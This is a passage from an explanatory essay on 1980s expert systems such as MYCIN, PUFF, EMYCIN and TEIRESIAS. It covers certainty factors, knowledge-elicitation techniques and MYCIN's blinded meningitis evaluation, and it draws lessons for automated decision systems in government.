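# Expert systems of the 1980s and the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck: lessons for automated decision systems in government

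## What was an expert system, and how did it reach a decision?

An expert system is a computer program that applies a store of specialist knowledge, usually if-then rules, to a problem that normally needs an expert. Researchers at Stanford University built several of the earliest in the 1960s and 1970s, for chemistry and medicine. Companies and public agencies took up the method in the 1980s, but much of the enthusiasm had gone by the early 1990s. Many builders attributed their difficulties to one step, knowledge acquisition, which meant getting what an expert knew into a form the program could use. The claim that this step limits expert systems more than computing power or reasoning method does is called the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck.

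Governments now use software to help decide who receives a benefit, who owes a debt and whom to investigate. Some of it follows rules that people wrote, as expert systems did. Other programs are trained on records of past cases, and some use language models. How far the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck applies to these programs depends on what an expert system contained and how it reached decisions. The best-documented example is MYCIN, a 1970s program that advised doctors on treating bacterial infections.

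### Knowledge on one side, reasoning on the other

MYCIN grew out of a collaboration at Stanford between computer scientists and specialists in infectious disease. Edward Shortliffe, a medical student, wrote his dissertation on it and worked with the computer scientist Bruce Buchanan. *Rule-Based Expert Systems* (Buchanan and Shortliffe, 1984) collects nearly a decade of the group's experiments.

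*Production Rules as a Representation for a Knowledge-Based Consultation Program* (Davis, Buchanan and Shortliffe, 1975) explains that a blood sample may show bacterial growth within 12 hours, but the laboratory needs another day or two to identify the organism with certainty. The doctor in charge, who may be a cardiologist whose patient has fallen ill after heart surgery, often has to choose a drug before then. No procedure guarantees the right answer, and most of what a specialist in infections knows is heuristic. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, the opening chapter of the 1984 book, illustrates the difference between an algorithm and a heuristic with a safe that has three dials. Trying every combination is an algorithm, and it will eventually open the safe. Listening for the tumblers to drop is a heuristic, which is quicker but may fail.

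MYCIN kept that knowledge in a knowledge base, the part of an expert system that holds the facts and rules of the field. Nearly all of it took the form of production rules, statements of the form "if these conditions hold, then conclude or do this". A separate general procedure, the inference engine, applied the rules to a case. A dialogue program asked the doctor questions and printed the advice at the end. In 1975 the rules, about 200 of them, took up only some 8K of the program's roughly 130K.

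The team kept the rules separate from the engine that ran them because they expected the medicine to change and did not yet know what the right rules were. For a fixed and well-understood problem, it would have been simpler to write the medical judgements straight into the program's instructions. Shortliffe would bring a working version to meetings with the two specialists, Stanley Cohen and Stanton Axline, and show them what followed from the rules they had stated the time before. To work this way, he had to be able to change a rule without rebuilding everything else. The programming language LISP made this easy because it treats programs and data alike. The engine could run a rule as code, while other parts of the program could read the same rule as text and translate it into English or display it to a doctor who wanted to know the reason for a question.

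The rules had no fixed order and were not written as a decision tree. Shortliffe explained in *Details of the Consultation System* that this was to keep the knowledge modular. Each rule was meant to make sense alone, so that an expert could add or delete one without disturbing the others. By 1978 there were almost 500 rules. The numbers attached to them complicate the question of how independent they really were.

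### DENDRAL and Feigenbaum's claim

The separation also reflected a view about where a program's competence comes from. Edward Feigenbaum, the Stanford computer scientist who did most to promote expert systems, wrote in *The Art of Artificial Intelligence* (1977) that a program's problem-solving power comes primarily from the specialist's knowledge it contains, and "only very secondarily" from the generality and power of its inference method. The paper also popularized the term "knowledge engineer" for the person who questions experts and writes what they know as rules.

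The program that suggested this was DENDRAL, which Feigenbaum and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg began in the mid-1960s. DENDRAL worked out which molecular structures an unknown organic compound could have, using data from a mass spectrometer, which bombards a small sample with high-energy electrons and records the fragments. To give plausible answers, the program needed very specialised knowledge of chemistry, much of which the team eventually rewrote as production rules. Feigenbaum recalled the standard reaction in 1967: it sounded like good chemistry, but what did it have to do with AI?

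His answer, first published with Buchanan and Lederberg in 1971, was based on a comparison with human experts. People are the best general problem-solvers known, but they are weak outside their own specialties. A chess master, for example, is unlikely to be an expert algebraist as well. If general ability does so little for people, a program with only general methods should not be expected to do much either. Davis and colleagues similarly reported that earlier general programs had yielded useful techniques, such as breaking a problem into subgoals, but that these techniques did not by themselves give high performance.

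Feigenbaum offered the claim as a hypothesis based on experience, and the evidence supports it only to that extent. In a series of projects, most of them from his own laboratory, adding knowledge had made programs better. None of these projects held the knowledge fixed and varied the inference method, the comparison needed to rank the two. The claim still mattered a great deal in practice because, if he was right, anyone who wanted a better program had to acquire more knowledge, and the inference engine could stay simple.

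### From hypothesis to data, and back

MYCIN's engine was simple enough to follow by hand. One of the rules that van Melle, in *The Structure of the MYCIN System*, used as an example is RULE036, which in paraphrase reads:

> IF the organism is Gram-negative, and it is shaped like a rod, and it grows without oxygen,
> THEN there is suggestive evidence (0.6) that it is a bacteroides.

The Gram stain is a dye test that sorts bacteria into two large groups. Bacteroides are bacteria that live mostly in the gut. The 0.6 is a certainty factor, the number MYCIN attached to a conclusion to show how strongly the evidence supported it.

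MYCIN mostly used backward chaining, which starts from a goal and works back to the data needed to establish it. Say the goal is to identify an organism from a patient's blood. The engine fetches a ready-made list of every rule that concludes anything about identity, including RULE036, and looks at the first rule's first condition. If that condition concerns the Gram stain and the patient's record contains none, finding the Gram stain becomes a new goal. The engine then fetches the rules that bear on Gram stains and tests their conditions in the same way. If the rules don't produce an answer, the program prints a question for the doctor. For items that a doctor probably has, such as laboratory results, the designers had the program prompt the doctor first and try to work out the answer only if the doctor did not know. If a condition still can't be settled, the engine ignores the rule. If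 all three of RULE036's conditions hold, it enters "bacteroides, 0.6" in the record.

The engine then tried the next rule about identity. An engine whose rules were certain could stop at the first success, but MYCIN's rules usually gave only partial support, so it tried every relevant rule unless one settled the matter outright. Davis and colleagues defended this as suited to clinical medicine, where one prefers to weigh all the possibilities. They also made each subgoal general. When a condition mentioned *E. coli*, the engine tried to determine the organism's identity, whatever it was, and so finished one topic before starting another. This put the questions to doctors in a sensible order, though occasionally one was not strictly necessary. The engine also saved effort by checking what was already in the record. If the record showed that the organism was round, the engine discarded RULE036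 at once and did not ask about oxygen for that rule.

Forward chaining runs the other way, from the data to whatever follows from them. If the record already contains laboratory results showing that an organism is Gram-negative, rod-shaped and grows without oxygen, a forward-chaining engine searches for rules whose conditions these facts satisfy, finds RULE036 and records bacteroides. That new entry may satisfy the condition of another rule, such as MYCIN's RULE060, whose only condition was that the organism is bacteroides and whose conclusion was a ranked list of drugs, with clindamycin and chloramphenicol at the top. The logic of each step is the same in both directions, but a backward-chaining program asks only for what bears on its goal, while a forward-chaining one draws every conclusion the data allow. MYCIN did contain a few forward rules, all of them matters of definition. If a doctor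 typed in an organism's identity with certainty, such a rule filled in its Gram stain and shape, so the program did not need to ask for them.

### Adding up uncertain evidence

Cohen and Axline used expressions such as "suggests" and "lends credence to" when they stated their rules. DENDRAL's rules had been categorical, so the MYCIN team had no method to borrow. They devised the certainty factor, a number from −1 (certain that a conclusion is false) to 1 (certain that it is true).

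The engine did two kinds of arithmetic with it. The first passed doubt along a chain. Doctors could qualify an answer, and if one was sure of the stain and shape in RULE036 but gave only 0.8 to growth without oxygen, the engine took the lowest of the three values and multiplied it by the rule's own factor: 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. The second combined separate rules that pointed to the same conclusion. For two positive factors a and b the result is

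a + b(1 − a)

If RULE036 gives bacteroides 0.6 and another rule gives it 0.5, the total is 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8. The first rule leaves a gap of 0.4 between its support and full certainty, and the second closes half of that gap. Reversing the order gives the same total, 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.8, which matters because the system's rules had no fixed order. The system treated any total between −0.2 and 0.2 as unknown.

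The team noticed that the formula pushes totals towards 1 even when the individual rules are weak. Ten rules at 0.1 each, for example, give about 0.65. The original version also totalled the evidence for and against a conclusion separately, then subtracted one from the other. Eight or nine supporting rules might bring a conclusion to 0.999, but a single contrary rule at 0.8 would then cut it to 0.199, just below the threshold, so MYCIN treated the conclusion as unknown. Around 1977 van Melle changed the formula for mixed evidence, and the same case then came out above 0.99.

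Under the definition that Shortliffe and Buchanan worked out, a positive factor such as the 0.6 in RULE036 is the share of the remaining doubt that the evidence removes. It does not mean a 60 per cent probability that the organism is bacteroides. If bacteroides had a probability of 5 per cent before the laboratory results, a factor of 0.6 raises it to 62 per cent (0.05 + 0.6 × 0.95). If it started at 50 per cent, the same factor raises it to 80 per cent. The factor and the resulting probability are nearly equal only when the starting probability is small. That is a reasonable assumption with dozens of candidate organisms, but it fails for a yes-or-no question, because one of the two answers must start at 50 per cent or more.

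In practice the numbers had an even less precise meaning. According to *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, another chapter of the 1984 book, a few came from published statistics, but most combined how likely a conclusion was with how harmful a mistake would be. *Pseudomonas*, an aggressive organism that resists most common antibiotics, was given extra weight so that the recommended treatment would cover it. A factor of 0.2 could also mean only that the expert had little confidence in the rule.

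Shortliffe and Buchanan had offered certainty factors as an alternative to probability theory. *Probabilistic Reasoning and Certainty Factors*, a critique by the physician J. Barclay Adams first published in 1976, showed that a substantial part of the scheme was probability theory with an unstated assumption that the pieces of evidence are statistically independent. This assumption is very restrictive. If a disease has a starting probability of one in eleven and one finding has a weight of 0.7, a second independent finding can have a weight of no more than about 0.04 before the implied probability exceeds 1. Experts who assigned weights rule by rule could not have known this. Adams also showed that certainty factors can rank hypotheses wrongly. If evidence raises one hypothesis from 80 to 90 per cent and another from 20 to 80 per cent, the first is still more probable, but its factor is 0.5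 and the other's is 0.75.

MYCIN's advice still compared well with that of physicians in a formal evaluation. Adams attributed this to its short chains of reasoning and simple hypotheses, and a 1979 experiment supports him. William Clancey and Greg Cooper, two members of the group, reran ten meningitis cases after rounding every rule's factor to a coarser scale. With only the values 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1 available, the list of suspected organisms changed in three cases and the recommended drugs in none. With only 0, 0.5 and 1, nine of the ten lists changed, but seven patients would still have received the same treatment. Ten cases are few, and one antibiotic often covers many organisms, which hides mistakes about the organism. Within those limits, the result fits Feigenbaum's view rather well. The advice depended mostly on the conditions that the specialists had chosen, and the arithmetic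 could be crude.

The numbers did, however, weaken the separation of knowledge from reasoning. In 1976 Victor Yu, who was writing the meningitis rules, gave many of them factors as small as 0.05 or 0.1, so that several weak clues together would pass the 0.2 threshold. Clancey objected that a rule that can never establish anything alone is hardly an independent piece of knowledge, and that Yu's numbers depended on the engine's cutoff and formula. Their colleague Jan Aikins wondered whether a doctor in Boston could add a meningitis rule without making the system worse. Yu replied that his clues really were independent. The dispute did not cause MYCIN to fail, but Aikins had a point that applies to any large collection of weighted rules, because a rule's text does not show all the assumptions behind its weight.

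Shortliffe himself later accepted much of the criticism. In *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, he and Heckerman described the theoretical and practical limits of certainty factors and recommended belief networks, which represent the links between causes and findings in a similar way but use actual probabilities.

### EMYCIN: the engine without the medicine

The Stanford group showed that an expert system's reasoning program could be reused with different knowledge. To build PUFF, which interpreted breathing tests at the Pacific Medical Center in San Francisco, they took a version of MYCIN, removed the rules about infectious disease and wrote 55 new ones about lungs. Feigenbaum reported that this took less than 50 hours of work with the expert and less than 20 person-weeks from the knowledge engineers. On 150 cases not used to write the rules, PUFF's diagnoses agreed with the expert's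 about 90 to 100 per cent of the time, depending on the disease and how closely the severity ratings had to match.

The emptied program became a separate product, EMYCIN. Such software was later called a "shell". *The Emycin Manual* (van Melle, Scott and colleagues) describes how a builder supplied rules for a new field, while EMYCIN provided backward chaining, measures of certainty, tolerance of missing answers, and a display of the line of reasoning. *A Domain-Independent Production-Rule System for Consultation Programs* (van Melle, 1979) lists systems in several areas of medicine and one in engineering, SACON, which helped engineers choose a method for analysing a structure.

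The EMYCIN shell is the best evidence that knowledge could be separated from the engine, since the same engine worked on blood infections, lung function and structural analysis. It is weaker evidence that the choice of engine hardly matters, because all these tasks were consultations in which a client answers questions and receives advice. The manual describes EMYCIN as suited only to this class of program. The engine also kept methods from its clinical origins, such as collecting all the available evidence before reaching a conclusion.

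A shell could not supply the rules. Bennett and Engelmore opened *Experience Using EMYCIN*, their account of SACON and a second system, by calling knowledge acquisition a "well-known and crucial bottleneck". Because the engine was already built, most of the remaining work was acquiring the expert's knowledge.

### Hand-coded and learned systems

An automated decision system is software that makes an official decision about a person or materially shapes it. In a hand-coded system, people write the rules. For example, a programmer might enter a benefits agency's rule that claimants with savings above a certain limit do not qualify, and the computer then applies it to every claim. In a learned system, a computer instead adjusts a formula until it fits past data, such as thousands of old claims that investigators marked as fraudulent or honest. The formula then gives each new claim a score.

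MYCIN was hand-coded in this sense, even though its rules used degrees of certainty. A person chose the 0.6 in RULE036, whereas a learned system would have calculated a figure from the records of earlier patients. Many systems combine the two approaches. For example, a formula fitted to past data might score each claim, and a hand-written rule might send every claim above a certain score to an investigator.

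## How were an expert's judgements turned into rules?

PUFF, the lung-function program that ran on MYCIN's engine, is a good system to follow from start to finish, because its builders wrote about it when it was new and again after several years of daily use. It took the results of breathing tests and produced the report that a pulmonary physiologist, a doctor who specialises in how the lungs work, would otherwise have dictated. Its rules came from one such physiologist at the Pacific Medical Center, and Feigenbaum noted that no medical textbook contained them. This is one of them, in paraphrase:

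> IF the patient has at least mild obstructive airways disease,
> and at least a mild diffusion defect,
> and a total lung capacity of at least 110 per cent of the predicted figure,
> and a ratio of residual volume to total capacity at least 10 points above the predicted one,
> THEN there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.9) that the disease is emphysema,
> and the report should state that these findings together indicate emphysema.

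In obstructive airways disease, air leaves the lungs too slowly, and in a diffusion defect, gases pass poorly between the lungs and the blood. Residual volume is the air left after the patient has breathed out as far as possible. Emphysema destroys the walls of the tiny air sacs, so the lungs overinflate and trap air, as the four conditions describe. Somebody had to choose the thresholds for overinflation, 110 and 10.

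Feigenbaum printed PUFF's report on a patient who had smoked the equivalent of a pack a day for 48 years and whose referral diagnosis was bronchitis. Total lung capacity was 127 per cent of the predicted figure and the ratio was 21 points too high, so those two conditions of the emphysema rule held. Other rules determined the degree of obstruction. Two measurements indicated moderately severe obstruction, each with a certainty factor of 0.7, and a third indicated severe obstruction with 0.9. MYCIN's formula combines the two weaker factors into 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.91, so PUFF graded the obstruction "moderately severe" by a margin of 0.01. If the expert had set one of the 0.7s at 0.65, the combined factor would have been 0.895 and the grade would presumably have been "severe". The emphysema rule applied either way, and PUFF reported a mixture of bronchitis and emphysema.

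### Run a case, ask the expert, change the rules

The engineers started from 100 cases chosen to cover the range of lung disease. Whenever a piece of the physiologist's knowledge became clear, they wrote it as a rule, added it to the knowledge base and ran more cases. According to Feigenbaum, when the physiologist looked at the results, he was sometimes surprised and sometimes frustrated by the gaps and inconsistencies, and by wrong diagnoses that followed logically from the rules he had already supplied. The engineers used those errors to decide what to ask him next.

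*PUFF* (Aikins, Kunz and colleagues, 1983) describes the later rounds. The team ran 107 cases from the laboratory's files, amended the knowledge base, and reran the cases until the physiologist was satisfied that the program's interpretations agreed with his own. Rerunning old cases was a sensible precaution, since a change to one rule sometimes unexpectedly altered the behaviour of others.

The first version took up to 50 hours with the expert, a physiologist, and up to 20 person-weeks of engineering. At forty hours a week, that is sixteen hours of engineering for each hour with him, though the ratio is rough because both numbers are upper limits. It suggests that even in a quick project, most of the labour went into working on what the expert had said rather than talking with him.

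Textbooks soon turned this way of working into a procedure. Vlaanderen (1990), in *Automated Knowledge Acquisition for Expert Systems*, summarised the standard steps: identify the problem, work out the main concepts and how they relate, choose a formal representation, implement it, then test and refine. The stages overlap in practice because the engineer goes back to the expert after each test. Vlaanderen also repeated the common advice to build a prototype very early, partly because experts are more likely to stay interested when they can see something running.

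Once the physiologist was satisfied with the rules, the PUFF team froze them and tested them on 144 new cases. He and a physician from another medical center, who had taken no part in the project, interpreted the same cases separately. PUFF agreed with the physiologist 96 per cent of the time and with the outside physician 89 per cent of the time. The two doctors agreed with each other 92 per cent of the time. These figures are somewhat generous, because two gradings of a disease counted as agreement if they differed by no more than one degree of severity, except when one was "normal" and the other "mild".

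The counts of diagnoses reveal more than the percentages. The project's expert diagnosed a diffusion defect in 53 patients, PUFF in 52, and the outside physician in only 35. PUFF had evidently picked up its expert's readiness to diagnose that condition along with his knowledge of it. The test doesn't show which doctor was right, and a program built from one person's judgements can't settle the question.

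Building PUFF went smoothly partly because separate if-then rules suited the physiologists, who had considered such a program for several years but had found it hard to reduce their criteria to a straightforward algorithm. Aikins and colleagues also stressed that the task fitted the method well. The body of knowledge was small, and everything PUFF needed came from the patient's history and a single laboratory, whose data were already in a computer and known to be reliable. Physiologists also tended to word their reports similarly from one patient to the next, so a stock of standard sentences covered most of what they wanted to write. MYCIN had none of these advantages, and its results often suffered because it contained no knowledge of the other diseases a patient might have.

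The hospital could not run a daily service on Stanford's research computer, so the team rewrote the rules as procedures in BASIC, a simple programming language, for the hospital's own machine. That version went into use in 1979 and had interpreted more than 4,000 cases by the time Aikins and colleagues wrote. The physiologist on duty checked each report and accepted about 85 per cent unchanged. Most of the rest needed only an added sentence comparing the results with an earlier visit, which PUFF could not represent. By then the BASIC version had 400 rules, while the Stanford version had 64. The two had become incompatible, and a change made in one was sometimes difficult to make in the other.

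The physician Robert Fallat, one of the paper's co-authors, later helped to invent a successor for the personal computer. *Pulmonary diagnostic system* (Fallat, Hsu and colleagues, 1989), the patent, describes a design that keeps the limits of normality, the grades of severity and the stock sentences in three separate files. It also describes an earlier personal-computer program, Micropuff, which also tailored its wording to the individual physician. Users accepted 75 per cent of Micropuff's interpretations unchanged.

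### Interviews

PUFF's builders left no script of their conversations, but other knowledge engineers wrote down their methods in detail. Nearly everyone began with an interview, and Shadbolt's *Eliciting Expertise* describes a structured form of it. The engineer first asks the expert for a ten-minute outline of the task, covering the possible outcomes, the factors that affect the choice among them, and the rules that connect the two. The engineer then takes each rule in turn and asks when it applies and when it does not, until the expert has nothing to add.

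The questions come from a short fixed list. Asking "Why would you do that?" turns a bare statement into a rule. Asking "When would you do that?" shows how general the rule is, and asking what would happen if some condition did not hold tends to produce a rule for the opposite case. In Shadbolt's example, a geologist explains that he looks at the grain of a rock because coarse crystals form when it cools slowly, deep in the earth. The engineer turns this into the rule that if the grain size is large, then the rock is plutonic, meaning that it formed at depth. The rule is usable, but it leaves out the slow cooling that explains why it holds.

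An interview yields only what the expert can put into words. Shadbolt also warns that experts often make a valid decision and then give a spurious account of how they reached it. This is a problem because the engineer's job is to record that account.

### Thinking aloud over cases

In protocol analysis, the expert talks continuously while solving a case. The engineer records everything, says little, and afterwards transcribes the tape. The engineer then breaks the transcript into pieces, such as a fact noticed, a test applied or a conclusion drawn, and looks for the rules that link them. In some versions, a second expert supplies the commentary, or the first comments later on a video of the session.

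One of Shadbolt's transcripts shows why this is both useful and hard work. A geologist picks up a specimen and almost at once names it as Shap granite, "because everybody's seen" it. Only then does he describe the large pink crystals, the clear quartz and the flakes of black mica. An engineer could turn those features into a decent rule for identifying Shap granite, but the geologist seems to have recognised the rock from memory.

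Having experts think aloud covers few cases, because each one takes so long to record and analyse. Talking can also worsen the performance the engineer wants to observe, much as drivers drive worse when they think about every gear change. Heatherton and Vikan (1990), in *An Introduction to Expert Systems and Knowledge Acquisition Techniques*, a survey for the US Air Force, still saw an advantage over plain observation, because the expert states the intermediate steps that the engineer would otherwise have to infer.

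### Repertory grids and card sorts

A repertory grid draws out an expert's knowledge indirectly. It is based on the psychologist George Kelly's theory that people understand the world through contrasts they form themselves, such as friendly against cold. The engineer collects items from the field and asks the expert how they differ, typically by presenting three at a time and asking how two are alike and differ from the third. The expert then rates every item on each of the resulting traits, using a scale that runs between two opposites. The engineer compares the ratings to see which items are similar and which traits are related.

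The small grid below uses a geologist's judgements from *Eliciting Expertise*. He gave them in a card sort, a related technique in which the expert repeatedly sorts cards labelled with the items' names into piles and names each pile. His piles work equally well as ratings.

| | Grain (1 coarse, 3 fine) | Colour (1 dark, 3 light) | Olivine (1 always, 3 never) | Quartz (1 always, 3 never) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
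| Granite | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Microgranite | 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Gabbro | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Basalt | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The engineer compares two rocks by adding up the differences between their rows. Granite and microgranite differ by 1 and gabbro and basalt by 2, while every other pair differs by at least 3, so the rocks fall into two families that the geologist had not named. The colour and olivine columns are identical, which suggests the rule "if a rock is light in colour, then it contains no olivine" (a green mineral common in dark rocks).

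The engineer now has a definite rule to check with the expert. The same geologist placed a rock called adamellite among both the light rocks and those that always contain olivine, so either the rule has an exception or he put a card on the wrong pile. Shadbolt mentions that experts shift their distinctions in the middle of a session. The engineer can't tell from the arithmetic which explanation is right, so he or she has to ask.

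A grid is regular enough for a computer to conduct the interview. Boose and Gaines (1989), in *Knowledge Acquisition for Knowledge-Based Systems*, listed several programs that did this, including ETS and its successor AQUINAS, which Boose and his colleagues at Boeing developed. Boose and Gaines used AQUINAS to compile a grid of 26 knowledge-acquisition tools, and complained that published accounts of such tools contained little evaluation.

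### What the comparisons found

In *Comparing knowledge elicitation techniques*, Schweickert, Burton and colleagues ran a controlled comparison of techniques for eliciting expert knowledge about lighting for industrial inspection. They compared a structured interview, a card sort and a version of twenty questions in which the engineer infers rules from the information the expert asks for. Shadbolt concludes from this work that an expert's opinion of a technique is no guide to its value. Experts are used to talking about their field and may be suspicious of sorting cards, but card sorts often yield as much as interviews.

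Burton, Shadbolt and colleagues reported the fullest test in *The efficacy of knowledge elicitation techniques* (1990). It involved eight experts in each of two fields, which Shadbolt, O'Hara and Crow identify as flint tools and pottery in their 1999 review of the whole series, *The experimental evaluation of knowledge acquisition techniques and methods*. Each archaeologist used one familiar technique, either an interview or thinking aloud, and one contrived technique, either a card sort or laddering. In laddering, the engineer and the expert draw a hierarchy of concepts together by asking for examples, alternatives and common features. The researchers rewrote everything they obtained as if-then statements in plain English, counted the clauses, and divided the count by the minutes spent on the session and the rewriting.

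Thinking aloud was the least efficient of the four techniques. It captured a good deal, including some knowledge that was difficult to get in other ways, but the transcripts took a long time to analyse. The contrived techniques did well and tended to bring out knowledge that the familiar ones missed.

Counting clauses may have overrated the card sort. Shadbolt's own example of a rule from a card sort has seven conditions for recognising andesite, a volcanic rock, and all seven add to the count. He points out that many of them may be redundant, because a geologist who knows that the grain is fine already knows that the rock formed near the surface. The time saved on transcripts is real, but the experiments are weaker evidence of how good the resulting rules were. Nearly all the experiments also dealt with identification or diagnosis, so they are a poor guide to planning or design.

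The same group tested 32 geology students against a standard answer, and each student's sessions covered only around 30 per cent of the field. The students seldom misidentified a specimen, so they knew more than the sessions had drawn out of them, and all 32 together gave good coverage. Repeating the test with 32 geography students on glacial landforms gave broadly similar figures. The 1990 study found that showing experts the rules obtained so far affected how much more they produced, but a later study with 24 experts found no effect. Software versions of the techniques did no better than pen and paper.

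In a study at the end of their 1990 paper, Burton and colleagues put people who knew nothing of a field through the same procedures, and these people produced plausible knowledge bases from common sense alone. An engineer new to a field therefore can't judge a knowledge base by how sensible it looks, and needs to test it on cases with known answers, as PUFF's builders did.

*First generation expert systems*, a 1988 review, concluded that no single method is always best and that engineers should choose one to suit the field, the task, the expert and themselves. It also criticised builders' tendency to overvalue textbooks and experts' own claims about how they solved problems.

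### TEIRESIAS: starting from the mistake

Randall Davis, who had worked on MYCIN, took a different approach in his 1976 doctoral thesis. His program TEIRESIAS let a doctor correct MYCIN's knowledge during a consultation, starting from a conclusion the doctor thought was wrong.

The doctor had to see the program's reasoning to find the fault. In an example that Feigenbaum reproduced, the program asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, and the doctor types WHY. The program replies that the answer will help to establish which group the organism belongs to. It lists what it has already established (the organism is Gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to grow with or without oxygen) and prints the rule it is trying. Under that rule, an infection acquired outside hospital would be strongly suggestive evidence (0.8) that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, the family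 that includes *E. coli*. The doctor can then type HOW and the number of any listed item to see how the program established it.

A doctor who disputed the final diagnosis could work back step by step in this way to where the analysis had gone wrong. The fault might be a bad rule or a missing one. The doctor then stated the correction in ordinary medical English, and if the wording was ambiguous, the program asked which meaning the doctor intended. Finally, it reran the consultation to see whether the new rule had fixed the error and whether the doctor now agreed.

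TEIRESIAS could also check a new rule against "rule models", which were summaries of patterns that it derived automatically from the existing rules. Suppose that most rules about an organism's category mentioned both its stain and its shape. If a doctor's new rule mentioned only the stain, the program could point out the omission.

This was an elegant use of the cycle that PUFF's builders went through by hand, and it gave the doctor a specific error to discuss, which is easier than describing one's expertise in general. But the doctor had to notice that the conclusion was wrong, so errors in kinds of cases that nobody ran would remain. The method also needed a fairly large set of rules to begin with, both to produce reasoning worth criticising and to supply the models. Rerunning one consultation shows only that the repair works for that patient, whereas the PUFF team went back over all 107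 cases.

### The bottleneck gets its name

In the same 1977 paper, Feigenbaum called acquiring domain knowledge "the bottleneck problem" in building practical systems of this kind. He was explaining why his group had written META-DENDRAL, a program that worked out rules of chemistry from data.

Feigenbaum argued that most of an expert's knowledge consists of good guesses and good practice learned from experience. Much of it, he argued, is private even when the expert is willing to share it, because the expert "knows more than he is aware of knowing." Feigenbaum thought this was why apprenticeships such as the medical internship exist. In his experience, this private knowledge came out only through painstaking analysis over many specific problems, by a second person or sometimes by the expert alone. Experts also draw on many kinds of knowledge at once, so the engineer has to pursue several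 kinds at the same time.

This account fits PUFF's building cycle fairly well. Yet PUFF was finished quickly, and Feigenbaum presented the speed as the surprising end of the story. That speed is compatible with a knowledge-acquisition bottleneck, given how the team had chosen the task, but PUFF alone is weak evidence for one.

The phrase spread anyway. Vlaanderen found that most authors on the subject quoted either Feigenbaum's paper or a 1983 textbook for the claim that knowledge acquisition was the bottleneck, then complained that little had been published about it. Heatherton and Vikan cited four works for the same claim but reported little empirical evidence on which technique suited which kind of knowledge. Such repetition adds nothing to the original argument. The 30 per cent coverage that Shadbolt and his colleagues measured is better evidence because it shows how much a knowledgeable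 person leaves out. However, it describes a brief encounter, whereas PUFF's engineers returned to their physiologist repeatedly.

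## How well did expert systems work, and what did they cost to keep running?

PUFF's builders checked its reports against two doctors, one of whom had supplied the rules. MYCIN's builders ran a stricter test, with judges from outside Stanford who did not know a computer was taking part. An earlier evaluation of MYCIN on blood infections had gone well, but the results were hard to interpret because the test was not blind and the specialists disagreed about the best treatment.

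### Ten patients with meningitis

*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) describes the new test. A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods or its meningitis rules chose ten patients from a county hospital's records. The cases were meant to be difficult and varied, with one to three viral cases and at least one each of bacterial, fungal and tuberculous meningitis. In six of the ten, a smear of spinal fluid had shown no organism, so a doctor would have had to choose drugs based on other evidence.

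The team summarized each case up to the point of treatment and ran MYCIN on the summary without changing the program. Eight people at Stanford prescribed treatment from the same summaries: five faculty members in infectious diseases, a research fellow in the same field, a senior resident (a doctor in specialist training) and a senior medical student. They could consult any book and take as long as they liked. With MYCIN's advice and the patient's actual treatment, this made ten prescriptions per case.

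The judges were eight specialists at other institutions who had published on treating meningitis. They saw the prescriptions in random order and a standard format. For each case, a judge first wrote a recommendation, then rated each of the ten prescriptions as equivalent to that recommendation, an acceptable alternative, or not acceptable. With eight judges and ten cases, a prescriber could receive at most 80 acceptable ratings.

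| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings (of 80) | Per cent | Cases acceptable to most judges (of 10) | Cases where a treatable organism went uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 | 65 | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty 1 | 50 | 62.5 | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty 2 | 48 | 60 | 5 | 1 |
| Research fellow | 48 | 60 | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty 3 | 46 | 57.5 | 4 | 0 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 | 57.5 | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty 4 | 44 | 55 | 5 | 0 |
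| Resident | 36 | 45 | 3 | 1 |
| Faculty 5 | 34 | 42.5 | 3 | 0 |
| Student | 24 | 30 | 1 | 3 |

Later accounts sometimes confuse the points with the percentages. MYCIN scored 52 out of 80 points, or 65 per cent, but the University of St Andrews' *Case Study*, a set of lecture slides, gives its score as 65 out of 80, which would be 81 per cent.

MYCIN scored highest, but only two ratings ahead of the best faculty member. The ten prescribers' ratings differed significantly, but this does not show that MYCIN was better than the specialists, because the student and the resident scored far lower than most of the others. The safer conclusion is that MYCIN prescribed about as well as good specialists on these cases, since three of the Stanford faculty were themselves qualified to serve as judges.

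The judges also disagreed with one another a great deal, which is why even the top score was only 65 per cent. In one case, most of them agreed with MYCIN's choice of drugs for tuberculosis, but two rated it unacceptable. MYCIN failed to win a majority in three cases, and each time it had prescribed penicillin alone. In one of these, a meningococcal infection, four judges had also prescribed penicillin alone, and the other four wanted a second drug as well. The hospital's own doctors had been more cautious, giving two or three drugs in eight cases, although one or none would have been enough in six of those. They never missed an organism, but extra drugs add side effects and the risk of further infection.

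Human prescribers missed a treatable organism seven times, five of them in the same patient with tuberculosis. The patient's week of headache and other neurological symptoms before admission was a subtle clue to that diagnosis. Yu and colleagues attributed MYCIN's success partly to the fact that a rare disease stayed in the system once someone had entered it. They also credited its up-to-date knowledge, since the recommended treatment for one case had appeared only in recent issues of specialist journals.

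Yu and colleagues acknowledged that ten cases was a small sample, though they also reported good results from several hundred others. The test did not measure whether doctors would use MYCIN or whether patients would do better if doctors used it.

### Why MYCIN never reached the wards

The MYCIN team had intended to try the system in the hospital. They never did, and they stopped work on its medical knowledge base in 1978, according to *Major Lessons from This Work*, the closing chapter of the 1984 book on MYCIN.

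*Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*, another chapter of that book, explains that the team held back from a trial because they expected doctors to reject MYCIN. Axline and Yu were also both leaving Stanford when the rules needed extending to other infections, money for that work was hard to find, and the computer scientists had become more interested in correcting weaknesses in MYCIN's design. These problems would not have prevented a trial, because the program already ran and a trial would have taken little extra effort.

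Most doctors were satisfied with how they chose antibiotics. A doctor who did want MYCIN's advice would have had to find a free terminal, log on and type answers to a series of questions, many about laboratory results already stored on other Stanford computers. When the research computer was busy, a consultation could take 30 minutes or even an hour. PUFF had avoided the need to type in results because its measurements were already in a computer. The MYCIN team considered linking the system to the laboratory's computers, but they lacked the resources and doubted that a research computer could offer a reliable service.

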